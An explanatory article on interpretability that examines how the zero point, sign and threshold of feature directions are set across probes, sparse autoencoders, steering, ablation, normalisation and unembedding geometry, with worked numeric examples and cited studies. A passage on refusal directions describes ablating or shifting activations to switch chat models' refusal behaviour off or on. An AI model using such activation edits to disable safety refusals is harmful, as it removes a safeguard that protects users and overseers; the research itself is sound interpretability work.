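# The zero point, sign and threshold of feature directions in neural networks

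## What a direction leaves unspecified

A neural network processes an input in layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers called an activation vector. A language model has one such vector at each layer for every token (a word or piece of a word). A vector with 4,000 entries can be treated as a point in a 4,000-dimensional space. Interpretability research studies what these vectors encode, and much of it rests on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that a network represents a feature of its input, such as the language of a text or the sentiment of a film review, as a direction in this space.

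In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) counted five papers that used the phrase "linear representation hypothesis" up to 2022 and 612 by December 2025. They argue that a claim about a linear representation is well defined only relative to a particular model, a place in the network, a definition of the feature and an evaluation dataset. Even when all four are fixed, a direction alone does not determine where the feature's zero lies, whether the negative side of the direction means anything, or how far along the direction an activation vector must lie for the feature to count as present.

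Let d be a vector of length 1 that points along the direction, and x an activation vector. The dot product d·x multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. This gives a single number, the projection of x on d, which is the position of x along the direction. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes an activation vector as a point that lies more or less far along thousands of directions, with its position along each reflecting how salient that feature is in the input. The dot product measures this position from a default starting point, the all-zero vector, whose projection on every direction is 0.

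### Where directions come from

Researchers who already have a concept in mind usually start from labelled examples. They can fit a classifier, called a probe, to the activation vectors of those examples. A linear probe computes w·x + b, where x is the activation vector, w is a weight vector and b is a constant called the bias. It predicts that the concept is present when the result exceeds 0. Difference in means is a simpler method, which takes the average activation vector of the inputs with the concept and subtracts the average for the inputs without it.

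Labels only help with concepts that somebody has thought of, and a layer may hold many others. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) used small networks to show that a layer can represent more features than it has dimensions, which they call superposition. The directions then cannot all be at right angles, so one active feature also produces small projections on the directions of others. This interference does little damage when each feature is rarely active.

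Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are meant to undo the packing without labels. An SAE learns a large dictionary of directions and rebuilds each activation vector x from a few of them. Each of its units, called latents, has an encoder direction e, an encoder bias and a decoder direction. *BehaviorBox* (2025), which uses an SAE to compare language models, gives the usual equations. A latent's pre-activation is e·x plus the encoder bias, and an activation function turns that number into the latent's activation. The SAE then multiplies each latent's decoder direction by its activation, sums the results and adds a constant vector, the decoder bias. The activation function in *BehaviorBox* is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with 0, so a latent can add its decoder direction to the total but can't subtract it.

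### Features that add and scale

Elhage and colleagues call a representation linear if each feature has its own direction and the network represents several active features, with values x₁, x₂ and so on and directions W₁, W₂ and so on, as the sum x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + … The sum has no constant term, so the activation vector must be all zeros when every feature has the value 0. The definition therefore puts the zero point of every feature at the origin.

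Chris Olah, who co-wrote the paper, revised the account in July 2024 in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, a collection of informal research notes. He wrote that the earlier wording had conflated two claims, that features are one-dimensional and that they behave linearly in the mathematical sense. He kept the second and gave it two parts. A network represents two features at once by adding their vectors ("composition is addition"), and a feature gets stronger or weaker as its vector gets longer or shorter ("intensity is scaling"). This also covers features with several dimensions, such as days of the week on a circle. As the intensity falls, each point on the circle moves along a ray toward zero, so the whole circle shrinks to zero. Olah briefly adds that a bias can shift the zero point for all features.

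Scaling has no meaning without a fixed zero. Twenty degrees Celsius is not twice as warm as ten, since the Celsius zero is a convention. Positions along a feature direction d have the same problem, because the direction alone doesn't specify where zero is.

Scaling a feature along the same direction by the same factor can have different effects, depending on the point from which its intensity is measured. In a made-up example, inputs without some concept average 3.0 along d, inputs with it average 5.0, and each group has a standard deviation of 0.5. If intensity is measured from 0, doubling it in every input moves the average input without the concept from 3.0 to 6.0, above the usual range for inputs with the concept. If it is measured from 3.0, that input stays at 3.0 and the average input with the concept moves from 5.0 to 7.0. If it is measured from the midpoint, 4.0, the two averages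 move apart, to 2.0 and 6.0.

A weaker notion of scaling avoids this problem. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) lists "scalability" among the stronger properties that a linear direction may or may not have, and requires only that feature strength vary monotonically with magnitude. Moving the zero point doesn't affect the order of magnitudes, since 5.0 exceeds 3.0 wherever one measures from. It does change their ratios, which the idea of intensity as scaling depends on.

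If activation vectors contain a constant part, inputs without the concept need not lie at 0. Suppose x equals a fixed vector b plus the weighted sum of features. An input that lacks the concept then has the projection d·b, plus any interference from its other active features, and this total can be any number, such as 3.0. Papers differ on whether to include b. *Model Directions, Not Words* (2025) includes it, while *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) defines the hypothesis without it. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) restates the 2022 formulation with a b that the original definition lacks. Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose had already pointed out in *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) that "direction" can mean either a linear function of the activation vector or an affine function,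 which adds a constant.

### Direction, reference point and rule

A formula with three parts keeps these matters separate. Write the reading of a feature as

g(d·(x − c))

where d is the unit direction, c is the reference point from which one measures position, and g is the rule that turns a position into an activation. With c at the all-zero vector and a g that changes nothing, the formula gives the plain projection. If g outputs 1 for positive positions and 0 for the rest, it gives the verdict of a probe. With ReLU as g it gives the activation of an SAE latent, up to a scale factor for the length of the encoder direction.

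Since d·(x − c) = d·x − d·c, the reference point c affects the reading only through the single number d·c, even if c has 4,000 entries. Shifting c by a vector u at right angles to d changes nothing, because d·u = 0, but shifting c a distance t along d lowers the position of every input by t before g is applied. A probe's bias is therefore another way of writing a reference point. If w has length 1, so that d = w, then w·x + b equals d·(x − c) for every c with d·c = −b.

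Marshall and colleagues derive the same result with a vector r whose length need not be 1. They measure an activation vector v from a reference point v₀ and get the position r·(v − v₀)/‖r‖², so the unit is the length of r. If r has length 2.0 in the example, the step from 3.0 to 5.0 is one unit. They zero out a concept by replacing the part of v parallel to r with the corresponding part of v₀, so the rest of v₀ doesn't affect the edit either.

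The split between c and g is partly a matter of convention. A ReLU latent with reference position 4.0 fires on exactly the same inputs as a latent with reference position 0 whose rule outputs the full position above 4.0 and zero below, as the common activation function JumpReLU does. But an input at 5.0 gets an activation of 1.0 from the ReLU latent and 5.0 from the other. So a list of the inputs on which a unit fires is not enough to determine where its zero lies.

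### Four objects under one name

Researchers use the word "direction" for at least four different objects, and each keeps different parts of the formula.

The vectors d and −d define the same line. Deleting a feature by subtracting each activation vector's projection on d requires only that line and the assumption that the component along it should be zero. Sonthalia, Uselis and Oh (2026) also use a line to define directional linearity in *Do vision models know that three is three?* A change of concept, say from two objects to three, must move the activation vector by some multiple of a fixed vector, and the multiple may be negative. Their score is an average cosine, however, so in practice reversed displacements do count against the hypothesis. They tested 46 vision encoders, which are networks that turn images into vectors. Within one kind of image, such as handwritten digits or raised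 fingers, the change from two to three had a consistent direction in every combination of encoder and image type. Across kinds of image, the direction carried over in only 46.9% of comparisons.

A ray starts at the reference point and extends in one direction, so it cannot represent a negative amount. Olah's features trace rays as their intensity varies. The latents of most widely used SAEs also trace rays because, as *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) notes, their activations cannot go below 0. *AbsTopK* (2025) argues that contrasts such as male versus female need a line instead, with the sign of the activation indicating the side.

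Difference in means produces a displacement, a vector of fixed length that one can add to an activation vector to strengthen the concept. This vector has a length and a sign but no location, because the subtraction cancels anything the groups share. Groups at 103.0 and 105.0 would give the same vector as groups at 3.0 and 5.0. Sonthalia and colleagues use the term additive linearity for the strict version of this idea, in which changing a concept from one value to another always adds the same vector, length included.

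A linear probe defines a half-space, which is everything on one side of a boundary at right angles to d. Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, give the usual criterion, which is that some vector r must have a larger dot product with every input that has the feature than with every input that lacks it. This criterion orders the inputs, but it doesn't set a zero point or a unit, and the boundary can be anywhere in the gap between the two groups.

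Hänni and colleagues prefer a stricter definition, in which the reading must be within a small error ε of 1 when the feature is present and of 0 when it is absent. This fixes a zero. In the example, the reading (d·x)/2 − 1.5 maps 3.0 to 0 and 5.0 to 1, although with this much spread in each group ε could not be very small. The bias of −1.5 sets the zero, but it doesn't appear separately in their notation because they fold it into r for brevity.

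Researchers can treat one array of numbers as several of these objects within a single study. Yao and colleagues cite work by Andy Arditi and colleagues on refusal, in which a chat model declines a request, as an example. Arditi's team computed one difference in means. They added it to activations at its full length, which treats it as a displacement, and they also normalised it and projected it out, which treats it as a line. Both interventions worked, and the team reported both as evidence for a single refusal direction. Yao and colleagues accept each operation but think the combined conclusion is stronger than either one supports.

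Probe weights and displacements also change differently when activations are rescaled. If the first entry of every activation vector is doubled and the weights that later layers apply to it are halved, the network's outputs stay the same. The first entry of a displacement doubles, but a probe must halve its first weight to give the same answers. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) calls the vectors that write features representation vectors and the vectors that read them probe vectors. In its illustration, the representation vectors for "cat" and "happy" are not at right angles, but a probe can still recover "cat" perfectly if its vector is at right angles to the representation vector for "happy". The d in the formula is a reading direction, so adding a displacement v to an activation vector shifts the reading's position by d·v, which may be less than the length of v.

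A direction doesn't specify how a change along it affects the model's output. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, removed the same SAE latent in many contexts in Gemma-2-2B, a small language model, and recorded how the output scores changed. Each removal subtracted a multiple of the same decoder direction inside the layer, but the resulting changes in the output rarely lined up along a single direction.

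### The three questions

In the example, d, the averages and the spread are all known exactly, which is more than an analyst usually knows, but three questions remain.

A direction does not specify where zero is. The reference point could be the all-zero vector, the average of the inputs without the concept, the midpoint between the groups with and without the concept, or the average over all inputs, which moves as the concept becomes more or less common. For example, an input that lies at 4.4 when measured from the all-zero vector lies at 1.4 when measured from the average without the concept and at 0.4 when measured from the midpoint.

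A direction d does not specify what a negative reading means. An input at 2.0 along d is positive when measured from the all-zero vector and negative when measured from 3.0. If the negative reading is the right one, it might indicate the opposite of the concept, a more definite absence of it, or an unrelated feature that happens to project onto d.

A direction also doesn't specify how far along it an input must lie for the concept to count as present. The input at 4.4 lies 1.2 standard deviations below one average and 2.8 above the other, but whether it counts as a case of the concept may also depend on how common the concept is, for example if only one input in a thousand had it. Some features have no such threshold. Prieto and colleagues distinguish presence-coding features, which are yes-or-no properties that a linear classifier can recover, from value-coding features, which are real numbers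 that an affine function of the activation vector approximates. They trained a small network to judge the relative positions of American cities, and linear probes on its embeddings predicted the coordinates of held-out cities, explaining 98% of the variance. Every city has a longitude, so a threshold for its presence makes no sense, but longitude does have a meaningful zero and sign, which people set by convention, with the zero at Greenwich.

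## Where the zero of a direction lies

Researchers measure position along a direction from several different points, and often don't name the point they use. In the running example, where inputs without the concept average 3.0 along d and inputs with it average 5.0, four common choices give these readings:

| Zero | Average without the concept | Average with the concept |
|---|---|---|
| All-zero vector | 3.0 | 5.0 |
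| Global mean, at 10% prevalence | −0.2 | 1.8 |
| Mean of inputs without the concept | 0 | 2.0 |
| Midpoint between the two averages | −1.0 | 1.0 |

The global mean is the average over all inputs, so it depends on prevalence, the share of inputs that have the concept. At a prevalence of 10%, it is 0.9 × 3.0 + 0.1 × 5.0 = 3.2. At 1% it falls to 3.02, close to the average without the concept, and at 50% it equals the midpoint, 4.0. An input at 3.5 therefore gets a positive reading at 10% prevalence and a negative one at 50%, although neither the network nor the direction has changed. The mean without the concept also depends on which inputs one collects as examples of absence.

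The gap between the two groups is 2.0 in every row, so any operation that uses only gaps is unaffected by the choice.

### Which operations need a zero

Steering changes a network's output by editing its activation vectors as it runs. The simplest version adds a multiple of a fixed vector v, so that x becomes x + αv. This doesn't require choosing a zero point, because the shift is the same wherever zero is placed. If αv has a projection of 2.0 on d, an activation with a projection of 3.0 moves to 5.0.

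Yao and colleagues note that for probes, the answer depends on whether the probe has a bias. A bias can compensate for any shift of the activation vectors, but the boundary of a probe without one must pass through the all-zero vector. If such a probe could use only the position along d, it would put both groups in the example on the same side of its boundary.

Reading a sign requires a zero, and so does clamping, which sets an input's position along a direction to a chosen value. If the zero is the all-zero vector, "set the feature to 2" moves an input to 2.0, which is two standard deviations below the average input without the concept. If the zero is the mean without the concept, the same instruction moves the input to 5.0.

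The zero is easier to overlook in cosine similarity, which is the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. Suppose two activation vectors share a constant part of length 10, and each also has an individual part of length 1 at right angles to it. Even if the two individual parts point in opposite directions, the cosine is 99/101, or about 0.98. Subtracting the constant part from both vectors changes it to −1. A shift of all activations therefore changes the cosine between raw activation vectors, but, as Yao and colleagues point out, it need not change the cosine after centring (subtracting the average). The cosine between two steering vectors is also unaffected, because steering vectors are displacements and don't contain the constant part.

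### Zero ablation and mean ablation

Ablation removes a feature, usually to find out what the network does without it. Zero ablation along d replaces x with x − (d·x)d, which moves every input to projection 0. In the example, 0 is six standard deviations below the average projection of inputs without the concept. Mean ablation removes the same component but then adds back the component of an average, so every input ends at 3.2 with the global mean, or at 3.0 with the mean of inputs without the concept.

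Both edits erase the same information, because afterwards all inputs have the same position along d. But the edits leave the activation vectors in different places. Zero ablation moves the vector of an input without the concept by 3.0, even though there was no concept to remove. It moves the vector of an input with the concept by 5.0, of which 3.0 is common to all inputs. If the network's output then gets worse, the cause may be either the loss of the concept or the activation vectors' new position, where no ordinary input would put them.

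Marshall and colleagues found a network in which this made a visible difference. They studied refusal in ten open-weight chat models, and their results are also evidence about where the zero of a behaviour lies. They object that earlier methods treat the all-zero vector as the point where a behaviour is absent without justifying it, although typical activations are often far from that point and the typical level of most behaviours isn't "none". Their own method, affine concept editing, measures from r⁻, the average activation vector of examples without refusal. With r⁺ as the average of examples with refusal and r = r⁺ − r⁻, the edit is

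v′ = v − proj(v) + proj(r⁻) + αr

where proj takes the part of a vector that is parallel to r. They derive both r⁻ and the length of r from one requirement, which is that the edited activations should have the average of the non-refusal examples at α = 0 and the average of the refusal examples at α = 1.

In the running example, with the concept in place of refusal, α = 0 sends every input to 3.0 and α = 1 sends every input to 5.0. Contrastive activation addition, which adds r without any ablation, moves the two group averages to 5.0 and 7.0, so the result still depends on where an input started. Arditi's team had also tried zero ablation followed by adding r. In the example, that would send every input to 2.0, below the average for inputs without the concept.

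Marshall and colleagues edited all tokens at a single layer near the middle of each model, and had Llama 3 70B Instruct judge whether the responses were refusals. They wanted α alone to determine the behaviour, whatever the prompt. In Llama 3 8B Instruct, addition left a clear difference between harmful and harmless prompts at the same α, while the affine edit brought the two refusal curves much closer together. In Hermes Eagle RWKV v5, a recurrent network, zero ablation produced strings of unrelated characters, while the affine edit at α = 0 produced coherent text. When they inspected the activation vectors, they found that zero ablation was too strong an intervention in this model, though not in Llama 2. This is probably because the constant part has a large component along r in the RWKV model and a small one in Llama 2, where the all-zero vector therefore works well enough as the zero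 point.

This is good evidence against using the all-zero vector in that one model. It is weaker evidence for r⁻ in particular, because any reference point among ordinary activations, such as the global mean, might also have kept the text coherent. The two refusal curves for Llama 3 8B Instruct came closest together near α = −0.5 and α = 1.5, which correspond to 2.0 and 6.0 in the example, so the group averages were not quite the points at which the behaviour was fully off or fully on.

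LEACE (least-squares concept erasure), which Nora Belrose and colleagues introduced in 2023, is a more general relative of mean ablation. It gives the groups with and without a concept the same average activation vector, so no linear probe can do better than a constant guess. It makes the smallest mean squared change of any affine edit that achieves this. LEACE measures from the global mean and leaves that mean unchanged, so its formula contains a constant term. If activations varied equally in all directions, LEACE would be mean ablation along the difference in means, and would put every input in the example at 3.2. A sensible reference point doesn't guarantee a good edit, however. In the preliminary experiments of Marshall and colleagues, LEACE did not improve control over refusal and in many cases made it worse.

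### Averages as baselines

Difference in means needs a contrasting group, and some concepts have no obvious opposite. A genre of fiction is an example.

Jorgensen, Cope and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring*, subtract the average over a sample of training text instead. They write each activation vector from a target dataset as

xᵢ = αᵢf + b + vᵢ

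where f is the vector they want, b is the constant part and vᵢ is everything specific to that one example. If the vᵢ average out to zero, the average of the target dataset approaches αf + b, with α the average of the αᵢ. The average over training text approximates b, so the difference between the two averages gives f up to a scale factor.

They took such averages from fantasy, science fiction and sports stories at layer 29 of GPT-2 XL and ranked the model's vocabulary by dot product with each average. Without centring, the constant part was so large that the same five words ranked highest for all three genres, namely "unthinkable", "enormous", "massive", "immense" and "fateful". After centring, the top five included "enchanted" and "magical" for fantasy, "interstellar" for science fiction and "victorious" for sports.

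Centring also improved steering. When GPT-2 Small continued comments from a dataset of toxic comments, a vector from "loving" text lowered the toxicity of the continuations more when centred. Another test used function vectors, which are meant to make a model carry out a task such as naming a country's capital. Adding an uncentred average at layer 15 of GPT-J-6B gave 29.2% accuracy across six tasks, and adding a centred one gave 45.7%. Most of the gain came from two tasks, naming capitals and translating English into French.

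The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence that centring helps. Centring did not help at every layer of GPT-J-6B. Jorgensen and colleagues measured how far each layer's activations were offset from the all-zero vector, and differences in this offset did not appear to predict where centring helped. If the gain comes simply from removing b, it should be largest where b is largest.

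Training text will usually contain some examples of the concept. If a share p of the sample has it, and the sample otherwise resembles the inputs without the concept, mean-centring produces (1 − p) times the difference in means. In the example this is 1.8 instead of 2.0, so the steering vector is slightly shorter but keeps its direction. If the baseline text differs from the target text in other ways, such as length or register, the vector will include those differences as well.

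A baseline can also be far smaller than a sample of training text. In *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One*, Wybitul, Rando and colleagues (2026) represent a word such as "Jupiter" by its activation vector minus the average for 100 baseline words. They then adjust the pixels of an image until its representation at the same layer of Gemma 3 4B has a high cosine similarity with that of the word. They centre the vectors because the part that all words share would otherwise dominate the cosines. For images, they subtract the average activation of the patches of a plain grey image. Words and images thus have different zeros in the same layer, and the zero for images comes from a single neutral input. With these baselines, GPT-5 recognised more than half of the animals in images made from layer 1, when told that the image showed an animal. The baselines evidently work for this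 purpose, although others might have worked too.

An edit that replaces the whole activation vector depends on every part of the reference point, unlike a reading or an ablation along d. In *MAXBENCH*, Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues (2026) test such edits on concepts with many values, such as animals, countries and days of the week. They describe a concept by an affine subspace, the set of all points Lq + b. The columns of L are a few perpendicular directions, q specifies how far to go along each, and b is an offset. With b = 0, the set becomes a linear subspace, which passes through the all-zero vector. They draw a random point s from the set, replace the activation vector h with (1 − α)h + αs, and score the resulting text. The score runs from 0 to 2 and combines relevance to the concept, fluency, adherence to the prompt and variety.

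Their offset is the mean of inputs with the concept, which would be 5.0 in the running example and adds a fifth candidate to the table. In all four models they tested, methods did better with this offset than with b = 0. On Gemma-3-1B, the five affine methods scored between 1.54 and 1.59, while a single difference-in-means direction with no offset scored 1.04. A baseline that used the offset but no directions, scattering points evenly around the concept's mean, scored 1.39. The location of the centre may therefore have mattered at least as much as the directions in that model. The same baseline did substantially worse in the other three models.

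The test's design favours an offset. When b is 0, the sampled points scatter around the all-zero vector, and mixing them in pulls h toward a region that ordinary activations may never occupy. Adding the points to h would avoid this, but Appapogu and colleagues found that addition with single directions kept producing the same few animals or countries. Their comparison covers replacement, so it doesn't imply that steering by addition needs an offset.

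### Does the network have a zero of its own?

An analyst sets all the baselines so far using a dataset. Whether any point has a special role in the network itself depends on the computation that takes the activation vector as input.

An affine layer does not. It computes Wx + a, where W is a matrix of weights and a is a bias vector. If earlier layers are changed so that they produce x + t instead of x, replacing a with a − Wt restores the output exactly:

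W(x + t) + a − Wt = Wx + a

The two versions compute the same function, but their activation vectors lie in different places relative to the all-zero vector. Yao and colleagues argue that a quantity that differs between two such versions is a property of the parameters and not of the function the model computes. By that standard, if an activation vector feeds only into affine layers with biases, its distance from the all-zero vector is not a property of the function. They acknowledge a possible reply, that training produces one particular set of parameters and its geometry is a fact about that model. But any more general claim would need further evidence, for instance from repeated training runs.

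Most current language models do more than apply affine layers, however. They normalise the activation vector before the next layer reads it, and a common method is RMSNorm, which computes

xᵢ × gᵢ / √((x₁² + … + xₙ²)/n)

for each entry xᵢ, with a learned gain gᵢ. The denominator is the root mean square of the entries, which equals the length of x divided by √n. This length runs from the all-zero vector. A shift t changes it by an amount that depends on x, so no fixed bias in a later layer can generally undo the effect. Doubling x, on the other hand, leaves the output the same, apart from the effect of a tiny constant that implementations add to avoid dividing by zero. Doubling the distance from some other point generally changes it.

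If all the gains are 1, normalisation divides an input's projection onto d by a positive number, the input's root mean square. This keeps a projection of 0 at 0 and preserves the sign of every other projection, but not its size. For example, if two inputs both have a projection of 3.0 and their root mean squares are 1.0 and 2.0, their normalised projections are 3.0 and 1.5. A layer that reads the normalised vector therefore can't recover the original projection from the normalised one alone, unless the original was 0.

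This gives the all-zero vector a real but limited role in the computation. RMSNorm does not require a concept to be absent at projection 0, and in the running example almost no input reaches that value. The older LayerNorm subtracts the average of a vector's own entries before rescaling them, whereas mean-centring subtracts an average over many inputs. LayerNorm cancels only shifts that add the same number to every entry.

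The final step of a language model allows more freedom in choosing the zero. The model has an unembedding vector γ(y) for every token y in its vocabulary, and the probability that y comes next is proportional to exp(λ(x)·γ(y)), where λ(x) is the final activation vector for the text x. The softmax function divides each exponential by their total to get the probabilities. Adding the same vector β to every unembedding vector multiplies each exponential by exp(λ(x)·β), which is the same for all tokens and cancels in the division. The choice of zero in the unembedding space therefore doesn't affect the model's output, a point that *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) repeats in its setup. Moving the zero of the final activation vectors can change the output, because adding β to λ(x) multiplies the exponential for y by exp(β·γ(y)), which differs from token to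 token.

### Contrast pairs and concepts without an opposite

*The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) notes that, because of this freedom, the unembedding space is "only an affine space", in which differences between points have a meaning but no point serves as the origin. The paper defines a concept through pairs of words that differ only in that concept, such as "king" and "queen" or "man" and "woman". The model represents the concept if the differences γ("queen") − γ("king"), γ("woman") − γ("man") and so on are all positive multiples of one vector u.

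Such pairs cannot determine a zero for words. Adding β to every unembedding vector doesn't change the differences between them, so "king" and "queen" might lie at −1 and 1 along u, or at 100 and 102, in models with identical outputs. The pairs do determine a direction and its sign, because the words in each pair are ordered from male to female. They don't determine a length, because the gap between the words can differ from pair to pair.

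The pairs do fix a zero for contexts (the texts the model has to continue). Park, Choe and Veitch prove that, if the next word is either "king" or "queen", the log-odds of "queen" are a positive constant times λ(x)·u. The formula has no additive constant, so a projection of 0 means that the two words are equally likely, whatever the value of β. It doesn't show how likely the model is to produce either of them.

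Many concepts have no natural opposite. The opposite of "bird" could be "mammal", but the only opposite of "animal" is everything that isn't an animal. Park, Choe and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, handle such concepts by choosing the origin. They start from a requirement on steering: adding the vector for "animal" to λ(x) should make animal words more probable without changing the relative probability of "dog" and "cat", or of any other concept that can vary independently of "animal" or is a subdivision of it.

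This requirement means that all animal words must have the same dot product with the vector. If "dog" had a larger one than "cat", adding the vector would make "dog" more probable relative to "cat". Park, Choe and colleagues prove that all other words also share a dot product, and that the origin can be shifted so that this shared value becomes 0 and the value for animal words becomes a positive number b. They then give the vector the length b. Without spread, the running example would have every non-animal word at 3.0 and every animal word at 5.0. The origin would then move to 3.0, and the vector for "animal" would have length 2.0.

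Each concept fixes the origin's projection on one direction. In an n-dimensional space, n concepts with linearly independent directions therefore determine a single origin.

One can add and subtract concepts if their vectors have lengths as well as directions. The difference between the vectors for "bird" and "mammal" represents the contrast between them. The theory also predicts that the vector for "animal" is at right angles to the difference between the vectors for "mammal" and "animal". This means the "mammal" vector extends exactly as far in the "animal" direction as the "animal" vector does, which makes sense if mammals are fully animals. Stating this prediction requires vectors with lengths.

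Park, Choe and colleagues expect trained models to meet these conditions only approximately, with dot products that cluster around 0 and b and a spread that is small compared with b. In their experiments, they approximate the origin by the average unembedding vector of the whole vocabulary, so they use the global mean in place of the mean without the concept. At 10% prevalence, the error would be 0.2 in the running example, but most concepts are much rarer in a vocabulary. The smallest concepts they use cover 50 of Gemma-2B's 256,000 tokens, or about 0.02%, and for these the two zeros almost coincide.

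They tested 593 concepts from the noun hierarchy of WordNet, a database that sorts English words by meaning. For each concept, they estimated a vector from some of its words and projected other words onto it, using the vector's length as the unit. Held-out words with the concept scored near 1 and random words near 0. The score for random words is little evidence, because subtracting the vocabulary's average guarantees that random words average about 0 along any direction. The held-out words are more informative, since they no longer scored near 1 after the unembedding vectors were shuffled among the words.

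Critics have concentrated on the angles. Both papers whiten the space before measuring them, rescaling it so that unembedding vectors vary equally in all directions. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* (Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) argues that whitening makes almost everything almost orthogonal, so right angles appear even where the theory doesn't predict them. This seriously weakens right angles as evidence of hierarchy. It matters less for the choice of origin, because near-orthogonality alone would not put held-out animal words near 1.

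*Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) instead explains the hierarchy by how often words appear near each other in text. It predicts that the main axes of variation separate broad categories first and finer ones later, and finds this pattern both in word2vec, an older method for representing words as vectors, and in large language models. Under this explanation, the hierarchy is robust but doesn't require exact right angles between concepts. If this explanation is right, the steering requirement from which Park, Choe and colleagues derive their origin may not be the reason the geometry exists.

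Their method also applies only to the unembedding layer and to concepts whose members are single tokens. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) points out that it can't handle "Babe Ruth" as a member of "baseball player", and extends the study of hierarchies to intermediate layers. The softmax argument doesn't carry over to the activation vectors in those layers, because the network normalises them and processes them further before any softmax. The zero for these vectors has to come from another source, such as an average over inputs or, in a sparse autoencoder, a decoder bias learned in training.

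## How biases set the zero inside a sparse autoencoder

Besides the encoder bias a of each latent and the decoder bias b, a sparse autoencoder can have a third bias, a vector p that it subtracts from the activation vector x before encoding. If latent i has the encoder direction eᵢ, the decoder direction vᵢ and the activation zᵢ, the equations become

zᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ·(x − p) + aᵢ)

x̂ = b + z₁v₁ + z₂v₂ + …

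Here x̂ is the reconstruction of x. The vectors p and b have as many entries as x, while each latent has a single number a.

Suppose one latent reads and writes along d in the running example, where inputs without the concept average 3.0 and inputs with it average 5.0. If p and b both lie at 3.0 along d and a is 0, the latent's activation is 2.0 for an input at 5.0 and 0 for an input at 3.0, and the SAE reconstructs both positions along d exactly. If a is −1.0 instead, the latent fires only above 4.0, but the SAE still outputs 3.0 when the latent is off. An SAE therefore has two zeros along d, the position where the latent starts to fire, which depends on p and a, and the position of the reconstruction when the latent is off, which depends on b.

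For the encoder, only the combination of p and a matters, because

e·(x − p) + a = e·x + (a − e·p)

The encoder bias can therefore absorb p, just as a probe's bias can replace a reference point. In the example, subtracting 3.0 along d with a = 0 is the same as subtracting nothing with a = −3.0. *Gemma Scope* (2024), a collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 language models, subtracts the decoder bias before encoding during training, then folds the subtraction into the encoder parameters. Comparing encoder biases across SAEs is therefore misleading unless one knows what each SAE subtracts first.

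Encoder biases can always replace p, but the reverse isn't always possible. If activation vectors have 4,000 entries and the SAE has 32,000 latents, p has 4,000 adjustable numbers and the encoder biases have 32,000. The TopK SAE in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) keeps only the k largest latents for each input and has no separate encoder biases, so the offsets of its latents can't vary independently of one another.

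### Why SAEs subtract a vector during training

The subtraction is redundant in a trained SAE that has encoder biases, so any benefit must come from its effect on training. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) tied the biases by using one vector for both p and b, so the SAE measures inputs from the same point to which it adds its decoder directions. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) interprets this vector as the centre of the data in the linear representation hypothesis.

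Later descriptions of the 2023 recipe disagree about the vector's starting value. *Tied bias*, the AI Safety Foundation's documentation page for a replication, gives the geometric median of the dataset, which is the point with the smallest total distance to the data points. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (Simon, Adams and Zou, 2026) gives the mean.

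In April 2024 Anthropic published a recipe that subtracts nothing from the input before encoding and has separate encoder and decoder biases, both starting at zero. Its January 2025 recipe, by Conerly, Cunningham and colleagues, also has both biases. According to Simon and colleagues, it sets the initial encoder biases so that each latent fires at a target rate. Other groups kept the older approach. For example, Inaba, Inui and colleagues (2025) trained the TopK SAEs in *How LLMs Learn* with a tied bias that starts at the geometric median.

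Simon and colleagues explain when the choice matters. If μ is the mean activation vector and the biases start at zero, a latent's initial pre-activation is

e·x = e·μ + e·(x − μ)

The first term is the same for every input. Suppose one entry of x is always about 1,000 while the others vary around 0 with a standard deviation of about 1. A latent with a weight of −0.01 on that entry starts with a constant −10, which ordinary variation is too small to offset, so it never fires. Researchers call such a latent "dead". With a weight of +0.01, the latent fires on every input.

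The severity of the problem depends on γ, the length of μ divided by the length of the vector of standard deviations. Simon and colleagues derive that the share of latents whose initial pre-activation is never positive on 100,000 test inputs should be about Φ(−4.26/γ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This gives 1 in 100,000 at γ = 1 and about 39% at γ = 15. Across 454 combinations of model and layer, γ had a rank correlation of 0.82 with the measured share. In TopK SAEs, latents that are sometimes positive but never among the k largest are also dead. For the protein structure model AlphaFold3, starting the tied bias at the centre of the data reduced the share of latents dead at initialisation from 98% to under 5%.

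Training can in principle move the tied bias to μ, but it does so slowly when μ is large. In synthetic data with γ up to 5, the bias reached about 99% of μ within 200,000 steps. With γ around 20 it reached about 90% after 2 million steps, and with γ of 30 or more only 50–70%. The latents learned the mean faster than the bias did, because large inputs amplify small changes in encoder weights but not changes in a bias. As the latents learned the mean, the error signal that would have moved the bias weakened.

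A dead latent contributes nothing to the output, so its encoder weights and encoder bias receive no gradient. A change in the shared vector p can still raise its pre-activation above zero. When Simon and colleagues froze p, latents with permanently negative pre-activations stayed dead. Subtracting a trainable p can therefore revive dead latents during training, even though encoder biases could replace the subtraction afterwards.

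Centring also improved the surviving latents in SAEs trained on ESM3, a protein model with a large offset. A centred SAE with 2,048 latents captured 100 of 187 known biological concepts, compared with 73 for an uncentred SAE with 8,192. Centring made little difference in language models with small offsets, such as GPT-2. This may be why Anthropic could start its biases at zero and still report fewer than 1% dead latents.

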